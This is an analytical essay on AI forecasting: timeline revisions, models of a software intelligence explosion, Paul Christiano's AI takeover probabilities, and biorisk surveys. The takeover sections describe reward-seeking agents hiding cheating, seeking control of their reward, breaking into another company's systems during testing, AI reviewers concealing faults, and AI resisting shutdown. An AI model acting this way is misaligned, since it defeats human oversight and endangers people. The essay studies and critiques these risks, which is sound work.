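The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, and then began to move earlier. Good forecasters change their minds, so the revisions alone don't show whether the forecasting was good. That depends on whether new evidence caused the revisions and whether they were about the right size.

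Most of the shift to later dates came from corrections to the model rather than from events. Outsiders who used the AI 2027 model in spring 2025 were relying on errors that moved its forecast several years earlier.

The 2026 revisions look better, because Kokotajlo had said in December 2025 what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark progress kept up its pace or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and he was eager for data on coding uplift. He thought there would more likely than not be a slowdown within a year or two. The slowdown didn't come, the evidence on his list mostly pointed towards faster progress, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would.

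In his December post, Kokotajlo also wrote that he had private information favouring shorter timelines and expected to shorten his own within one to three months. A forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should make it immediately, because until then the published probability is not what the forecaster believes. The forecast dates moved later for most of 2025 and earlier at every update in 2026. Random noise would have made them jump back and forth, so this pattern looks more like forecasters reacting too slowly, though with so few revisions it could be chance.

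The size of the November change is harder to defend. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and put his 90th percentile at 2085. Eleven months later he thought that the harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. Strong enough evidence can justify such a change, and an observation to which the model gave less than a 4% chance should move the forecast a lot. But in August, AI's speed-up of research was among the indicators furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario, and in November the forecasters put it five months ahead. Only three months had passed, so most of that swing must reflect what they had learned about the effect AI was already having, and they learned it from a report whose best evidence Anthropic had redacted. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who shares their alarm, as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

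### How much depends on the forecaster

In August the three anchors produced nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo wrote that they had done so "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out the resulting dates, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement is worth less than he suggests. The inputs for all three anchors were chosen by one person, who already had a view about when AI would take over coding. Someone who expects this in 2028 will tend to find values for the required horizon, required revenue and present uplift plausible if they fit 2028, even without calculating the date. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs. The anchors also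 share the rest of the simulation, including its assumptions about how fast computing power will grow, so an error in those assumptions would shift all three dates together.

Kokotajlo counted the pace of AI 2027 as further agreement, but the scenario's date was originally his own. A better test would assign each anchor to a different person who had not seen the others' inputs.

The forecasters' disagreements help show how much the result depends on personal judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and data, but their dates for the Automated Coder were about two and a half years apart. About a year of the gap came from the inputs they chose, since Lifland's version of the model gave late 2030. The rest came from Lifland's later adjustment to mid-2032, which he made by judgement to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.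 Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. His intuition was that the milestone was less than five years away.

Lifland had good grounds for the adjustment, because he had pushed his superhuman coder date later than the AI 2027 model's, and corrections to that model then moved its dates later too. Halstead made a similar adjustment in August, reducing the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its almost 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. One of his reasons was that coding agents might become so capable that the main obstacle would be whether people could trust their judgement and motives, and their trustworthiness might improve more slowly than their technical skill.

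So far these precautions have made the forecasts worse, if METR is right about the present speed-up. All of them were based on the assumption that unknown factors would mostly cause delay, but the largest surprise of 2026 pointed toward faster progress. One surprise doesn't show that the assumption is wrong. Complicated projects usually take longer than their planners expect, and no company has yet announced an AI that meets the definition of an Automated Coder.

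### Why Mowshowitz stayed below 50%

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November change but not its size. On 18 November he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at "not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if 2028 ended without something close to such a system, assuming nobody slows down.

Mowshowitz gives no calculation, but his main reason is that observations of past progress are noisy, and when growth is exponential, a small error in how fast it is speeding up becomes a large error in the date. In the uplift table, for example, starting from 2x instead of 4x moves the Automated Coder's date by eight months, which can easily move the Superhuman AI Researcher's date across the start of 2028. He also thinks unforeseen factors could change how fast research goes, or what AI needs before it can do the research alone.

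Mowshowitz also suspects that some people are overreacting because they reacted too little before. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, so a report confirming it should not have changed people's views much. He made only minor changes to his own views after reading METR's findings, having already made the major ones. He worries that others now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

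This last criticism applies more to people who read the project's post as a prediction of superintelligence than to the post itself, which gives TED-AI roughly even odds. The two sides' forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher are close. Part of the difference may come from the project's assumption that there will be no substantial slowdown, since Mowshowitz mentions a slowdown as a further reason why dates could slip. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 55% chance without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 15% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, arrives at 47% overall. If the project means about 60% and Mowshowitz about 45%, whatever happens in 2027 will be less than 1.4 times as likely under one forecast as under the other.

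## Estimating how fast automated research would speed itself up

Even if AI research is automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, disaster need not follow soon. If progress continued at its present pace, a company that automated its research in December 2027 would have AI only one year more advanced by December 2028. Unless AI capable of automating research is already close to being able to take over, a forecast of takeover within two years depends on several years of progress happening in the months after automation. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought says it is most important to go slowly during this period because that is when the most extreme risks emerge.

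METR's measurement at Anthropic does not show whether progress would keep getting faster. That depends on whether the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forecasters usually study this question with computing power held fixed, since new chips and data centres take years to build. They call continued acceleration through better software alone a software intelligence explosion.

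### From research effort to doubling times

Daniel Eth and Davidson reduce the contest to one number, *r*, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far. Software has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much AI work. The result follows in a few steps:

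- For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.
- Once AI does all the research, doubling the software also doubles the AI workforce, so twice as much work gets done each month.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last one, and twice the workforce finishes it in 89% of the time the last one took. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 135% of the time.

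A two-year forecast depends mainly on how much progress fits into a year. Forethought very roughly equates a year of recent improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from hardware and spending, with a 30-fold increase, or about five doublings. The table uses that estimate and assumes that the first doubling after automation takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | One year of progress (5 doublings) | Three years (15) | Ten years (50) |
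|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 10 months | 20 years | never, in practice |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5 months | 15 months | 50 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 4 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 2.0 | 71% | 2.8 months | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling takes two months, every time in the table doubles, and three years of progress no longer fit into one year at an *r* of 1.2. Even at an *r* of 0.7, AI that can already do all the research would advance by a year's worth of progress within ten months. The last column should not be taken literally, because 50 doublings would make software about 10¹⁵ times as efficient on the same computers.

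### Estimating *r* from past research

When software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought estimates an *r* of 4 for computer algorithms in general, dividing 28% annual growth in efficiency by about 7% annual growth in programming jobs and degrees. Estimates closer to modern AI are lower. Epoch AI's median for image recognition is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4), and its central estimate for computer chess is 0.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate of 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2).

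Forethought adjusts these figures by judgement. It raises *r* by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had rapidly growing computing power to help them find better algorithms. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the measurements, and the final range still allows *r* to be above or below 1.

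In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and a colleague then simulated the explosion's size and speed. Tadepalli gives their central value for *r* as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 60% as long.

The simulation also needs a limit on how far software can improve. Davidson estimated the limit by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, and having others review the answers. When a reader objected, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

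The initial speed-up is uncertain too. Forethought guessed in March 2025 that automation would cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two months. It reasoned that the computers used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and would soon be able to run millions. But the first automated researchers may need a lot of computing power for each task. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand people.

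In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, are more confident about the number of workers. They estimate that one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. Using values of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back.

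In the simple model, if *r* is 1.9, the top of that range, software efficiency has to double 7 times, about a 130-fold improvement, before progress is ten times as fast. If *r* is 1.2, the bottom of the range, it has to double 20 times, a million-fold improvement, and *r* would have to stay at 1.2 throughout. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limits, though they see no reason to think those limits are just above the level of the first AI researchers.

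### Whether research would run out of computing power

In 2025 sceptics could still argue that AI was too weak for any of this to matter soon. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own. AI has since improved enough that this argument no longer holds. The main objection now is that experiments need computing power, which doesn't grow with the number of AI workers.

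Davidson states the objection and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The calculation uses a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, both relative to today, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed however much labour the company adds. With computing power fixed, the formula gives these results:

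| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times as much labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5x | 6x |
| −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 32x | no maximum |

Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would end before AI became even ten times as efficient. Davidson replies that such estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research would change it by several powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson talked to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping failed ones early, and a maximum speed-up below 10x now seems implausible to him. He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0.

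Davidson thinks that within this range computing power would make little difference early on. That is true with 10 times as much labour, where the speeds are 2.8x and 3.2x. With 1,000 times as much, the speeds already differ by a factor of three, which could mean superintelligence arrives in two years rather than this year.

Davidson also replies that research needs experiments, not computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and these don't take less computing power as the largest models grow. Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's computers could run far fewer such experiments by the end of it. The number fell because the largest training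 runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the dispute with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from how the companies changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be plausible. If it is below 1, computing power limits progress, and an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could cause one.

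The two versions of the analysis give opposite answers about whether labour can replace computing resources. When they count raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute. When they count experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive.

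The data are too limited to establish which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. They warn that it could make the second estimate, which the sceptics' argument depends on, badly wrong.

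Parker Whitfill returned to the question with Anson Ho of Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The paper is the source of the values for *r* that Chan and colleagues use, but it also contains a calculation in which software progress slows down. At a leading company, computing power had been growing about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency 3-fold. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort produces an *r* slightly below 1. If computing power then stops growing, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by just 26%, because labor has only the remaining third of the weight. The next doubling of software efficiency needs about twice as much effort as the last, so it takes 1.6 times as long. Most of this slowdown comes from the two-thirds weight, which is an assumption about how research works.

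Evidence from the history of algorithms favours the sceptics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of many new methods will still work there.

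After weighing these arguments, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite limits on computing power. By Forethought's measure, that increase equals a little over three years of progress. The estimate assumes AI has already automated research.

### Waiting for the next model to train

Even with an unlimited supply of good ideas, building them into a working model takes time, because the model has to be trained. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more and found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an explosion. In the simple model with an *r* of 1.2, three years of progress take 7.5 months. Only two three-month training runs fit in that time, so each new model would have to be about 180 times as efficient as its predecessor.

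In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time from one AI to the successor it builds. The usual equations leave it out. Ord proves that, however large the improvements become, progress can't approach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes three months, and four in a row improve software efficiency 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-fold, progress is faster than exponential. After a year, though, the software is 1,024 times as efficient, or about two years ahead by Forethought's yardstick.

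Companies could shorten the time they spend on retraining. Forethought suggests that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. It could also keep improving one model after its main training, as companies already do. Retraining is therefore more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it, though a six-month delay could be enough to make a forecast for the end of 2028 wrong.

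### Tasks that AI still can't do

The simple model starts when AI can do all the research, and treats many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only does more work per unit of computing power, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same computers over more work.

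Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is learning new tasks. In the central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. The resulting measure of returns is 3.45, well above the required 1, though the range is 0.6 to 8.2. The estimate assumes that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of 96 tasks METR has timed, and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon.

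Efficiency is the tighter constraint. Tadepalli's equivalent of *r* is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the main objection.

Passing the threshold would not by itself make a two-year forecast come true. At 1.07, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the last, so a thousand-fold improvement in software raises the pace of progress by less than 60%. Most of the speedup would come from the initial jump when research is automated.

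Better data could narrow the range considerably. In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide computing power between uses and how much of their research budget goes to machines instead of people. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning different computing budgets to research projects. If projects with small budgets made nearly as much progress as the others, computing power would seem to limit progress less than Epoch AI has argued.

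## Paul Christiano's forecast of a possible AI takeover within a year

A software intelligence explosion would produce very capable AI, but a takeover would also require people to lose control of it. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the most influential researchers in AI safety, argued publicly that both the explosion and the loss of control could happen within a year.

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique made ChatGPT possible. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in people's interests. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises. In September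 2026 he joined the Foundation's board and the board's safety committee.

Christiano set out his case in the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He and Wiblin later published the text through 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. On 16 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with Christiano. In both the lectures and the interview, Christiano spoke for himself and not for OpenAI.

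### The numbers and their conditions

Christiano's probabilities refer to different events and assume different things:

| Date | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover in which many or most people die, no date given | 10–20% | None |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | None |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover, no date given | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
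| 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | No slowdown |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |

The first row comes from Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. The second comes from a footnote, which Christiano (2026) described in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* as a way of stating subjective beliefs. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover.

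*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives the forecast in the fifth row as a single figure, but Christiano's wording is less precise. On a ratio scale, any probability above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%. His September estimate of 4% would already fit that wording, so the two statements don't prove that his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks.

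He became more worried in that time. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% two months before the lectures to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. If nothing else had changed, this would raise the risk of a takeover by a third, from 4% to a little over 5%. If his new estimate was truly 10%, he must also have changed his mind about something else, perhaps how soon superintelligence would follow.

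### Why the numbers can't simply be multiplied

To estimate the chance of a takeover by November 2027, we would multiply the one-in-three chance of superintelligence by the chance of a takeover by that date if superintelligence exists by then and nobody has slowed down. Christiano hasn't given the second number. Using the even odds of takeover in its place gives 17%, which is wrong because those odds describe what eventually happens if developers take the fastest and easiest route, and they already include the uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence arrives.

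That number could be well above 50%, because he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without much better alignment, meaning methods that make AI pursue the goals people intend. It could also be well below 50%, because a superintelligence that arrives in October would have only a few weeks left to take over within the forecast's year. The 17% would apply only if there were no slowdown.

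The following chain is an illustration. Only the 33% is Christiano's, and each probability assumes that the links above it hold.

| Link | Inputs in the spirit of Christiano's case | Sceptical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down substantially | 80% | 70% |
| Superintelligence exists within the year | 33% | 5% |
| It tries to take control from people | 70% | 30% |
| It succeeds before the year is over | 60% | 20% |
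| The whole chain | 11% | 0.2% |

The two people's totals differ by a factor of about 50, but their estimates for three of the four links differ by a factor of three at most. They disagree most about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Someone who accepted 33% for that link and kept the sceptic's other estimates would get a total of 1.4%.

A long chain can also make a forecast look less likely than it is, because people tend to judge each link separately, as if the world still looked as it does today. If superintelligence arrives within a year, research must have moved very fast, leaving little time to test the AI's motives or repair its faults. That makes the last two links more likely. The chain also leaves out takeovers by AI that falls short of superintelligence and takeovers that happen despite a slowdown.

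### Faster research

Christiano expects superintelligence soon mainly because AI may be about to speed up AI research as it has sped up mathematics. According to BetaKit, he told the Toronto audience that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than there had been in the previous decade. He also cited a test based on paid freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November. The other large influence on his views was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

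OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. In September, Christiano estimated it would take several months to several years. He thought the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it sounds, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while many ideas in machine learning have to be tested in expensive experiments. Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but he points out that companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it than into automating mathematics.

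In his second lecture, Christiano argued that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. Getting there in one year would require progress to average four times that pace. At a steady double pace, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, it would take two years. A takeover might need far less than billions of such systems, but his forecast for November 2027 still depends on progress continuing to speed up.

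### Training that rewards high scores

Reinforcement learning rewards AI agents for scoring well on tasks, so it reinforces cheating that goes undetected. Penalizing the cheating that developers catch can also favour cheating that is harder to catch. Christiano argues that the agents therefore learn to pursue high scores, a goal that only partly overlaps with what their developers want.

Seeking a high score can lead to takeover because the most reliable way to get one is to control whatever decides the score. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) makes the general argument that an agent that maximizes its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can do so confidently, which requires preventing people from interfering. Cohen describes several remedies, such as training AI to imitate people or to care only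 about the near future, but all of them seem to make it less capable, so a company that adopts one may fall behind its competitors.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI models being tested broke into another AI company's systems, showed that current models will sometimes take serious unauthorized action to get a better score. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the models didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says this and similar events have caused only "very small-scale harms".

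Those missing parts are a large share of what a takeover requires. Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with Christiano, lists several ways such an incident could stop short of one. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that going on was too risky, or people might notice while undoing the damage was still practical. He thinks many people's views depend on whether an incident could grow until nobody can reverse it, and he doubts that they believe it could. No incident so far has tested this, because the models involved were too weak to resist a determined effort to stop them.

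### Weak security and late warnings

Poor security matters to the argument mainly because it makes slowing down dangerous. If a company stops work on its newest model because it can't be trusted, but thieves have taken the model or the methods behind it, a less careful rival can continue, and the company will feel pressure to restart. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing their security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Until then he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, though he admits few people agree.

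If the fix takes a year, it will come too late for the period Christiano's forecast covers. Mowshowitz adds that nobody could protect a widely deployed model against a government's spies, because copies run in data centres belonging to several cloud companies. A model that a company keeps to itself would be easier to guard, and in Christiano's scenario the most dangerous models exist inside a company first.

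The people responsible for stopping a dangerous project may also learn of the danger too late. Christiano expects large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so companies will rely on AI to measure and review other AI. An AI reviewer with the same faults as the model it reviews might miss the problem or hide it.

OpenAI's safety committee has the formal power to halt releases. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* replied that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally before release. OpenAI's commitment to California's attorney general also lets the committee require other safety measures, but it is unclear whether the committee could use them in time to stop an internal project.

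However, defenders will have AI too. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument also assumes that the defending AI is trustworthy, so it is weakest if all the leading models have learned to chase scores in the same way.

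### From superintelligence to takeover

In the second lecture, Christiano describes how a takeover could unfold and what advantages AI would have over humanity. AI systems could be better than people at hacking, politics and persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and developing new weapons. They could also outnumber people and work much faster.

Christiano doesn't think people could rely on switching the systems off. By then, governments and companies might depend on them, and anyone who gave them up alone would be at a disadvantage. Shutting them down would therefore require many people to agree, and the AI could interfere with their attempts to coordinate.

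Physical limits are the most serious problem for a one-year forecast. multipliercg (2026) notes in *A personal letter on transformative AI* that experiments take time and that institutions can be slow even when superhuman AI is available. Factories, power stations and chip plants also need workers, and no AI could replace them all within a few months. An AI that seized control in 2027 would have to persuade, pay or threaten many people to keep them working for it.

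This makes a quick extinction much less likely than a quick loss of control. Under Christiano's definition, a takeover requires only that people can no longer stop the AI. An AI could try to achieve that with existing machines and institutions, even if most businesses were still slow to adopt AI. But it would need human cooperation, which would give people more chances to notice and resist. That is a reason to give the last link a probability well below 100%.

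### Critics and replies

Some critics reject such probabilities. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who founded AMI Labs, considers any figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that a 10% estimate from Hinton was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

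Christiano agrees that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to calculate a rate from. He says that any number, whether 10% or 90%, is somebody's subjective opinion. That is also true of very low numbers. LeCun calls every estimate a guess, but then makes a rough estimate himself when he says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The lack of a model is still a weakness, because nobody else can change one of Christiano's assumptions and see how the result changes.

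Outsiders can't check all of Christiano's evidence. Parts of METR's report are redacted, and he complains that companies hold the key information. As a member of OpenAI's safety committee, he may also know things he can't cite.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argues that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warning, since someone who believed it would be trying to shut the company down. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organizations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. A LessWrong commenter suspected the opposite bias, that Christiano was softening his tone because he is a director.

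Christiano replies that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acts well, and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify from outside. He told LessWrong readers that he owns no OpenAI shares. His possible motives could bias his estimate in either direction, so they are a poor guide to whether 10% is too high or too low.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investor, accepts the first half of the chain but rejects the rest. In his interview with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he says he expects AI to start improving itself within a year but sees no chance that all humans will die by 2050. He argues that many AI systems will compete, that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a self-improving AI would still have to build things.

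The points about money and construction count heavily against a takeover within months. Competition is less reassuring, because Christiano's definition allows for many AI systems. Rival companies could each lose control of their own AI, especially if they trained their systems in similar ways. Narayanan's estimate of zero is for extinction, so it doesn't directly contradict a 10% chance of takeover. A probability of zero is also hard to defend, because no evidence could raise it.

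Other people who accept the whole argument expect the events it describes to happen later. StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), a summary of an August interview with Patel, reports that Greenblatt expects fully automated AI research in 2030 or 2031 and superintelligence in 2032 or 2033, and that he puts the chance of some form of takeover by 2040 at 35–40%. The interview came before METR's report and the October results in mathematics. Christiano also places much of the risk beyond the first year.

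Hinton's support was a reaction to Christiano's forecast, not a second independent forecast. He used to say that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, and in November he told an audience that hearing Christiano speak of the next 18 months was terrifying.

Christiano's record suggests that his forecasts have been too slow. The show notes for *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his 2023 interview with Patel, list his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which Patel called relatively modest. Christiano now says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. That is a good reason to bring his dates forward, but he could also be overcorrecting. His view of how a takeover would happen has changed much less than his view of when. In 2023 he already imagined a transition of about a year from AI that was "a pretty big deal" to rapidly accelerating change.

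### What 2027 could show

If no takeover has happened by November 2027, that alone will be weak evidence about Christiano's forecast, because a sceptic who said 0.2% gave that outcome only 1.1 times the probability given by someone who said 10%. The separate links can provide better evidence sooner.

The clearest evidence of faster research would be a surge in machine learning like the one in mathematics, along with accelerating growth at several companies. If growth stayed at its present rate throughout 2027, superintelligence would probably arrive later than Christiano fears. His forecast would be weakened much more if a company automated nearly all its research and its progress barely sped up over the next six months, because that would test the feedback loop directly.

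Christiano's account of AI motives would become much more plausible if an AI kept trying to hold on to control after getting its score, or worked against the people who tried to stop it. Neither was seen in July 2026. A steady fall in cheating as models became more capable would count against his account, provided investigators also looked for cheating the models had learned to hide.

Security and oversight are easier to judge from outside. The probabilities of the forecast's last steps should fall if independent testers fail to break into the leading companies, or if a safety committee stops a dangerous internal project before it causes harm. They should rise if amateurs break in again, or if a company takes weeks to discover a serious incident.

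A real slowdown would leave the one-in-three forecast untested. It would also reduce the risk Christiano is warning about, unless someone had already stolen the models or the methods behind them.

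## Forecasting AI-assisted epidemics

An epidemic started with AI's help wouldn't require superintelligence, unlike the takeover that Christiano fears. The best-known forecast of this danger is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind ChatGPT.) The median expert in the study thought the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached a certain level of ability, and AI had reached that level before the study came out.

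### The survey and its conditions

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting geopolitical events. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the experts as faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people from similar circles. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and the rest had expertise in only one.

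Each forecaster estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and with safeguards in place. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The first estimate includes epidemics that have nothing to do with AI, so a forecaster's estimate of AI's effect is the difference between that baseline and their later answers.

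The table shows the experts' medians for 2028. The superforecasters' answers were similar. To turn a yearly risk *p* into a two-year risk, start with the chance of getting through one year without an epidemic, which is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*)², so

two-year risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

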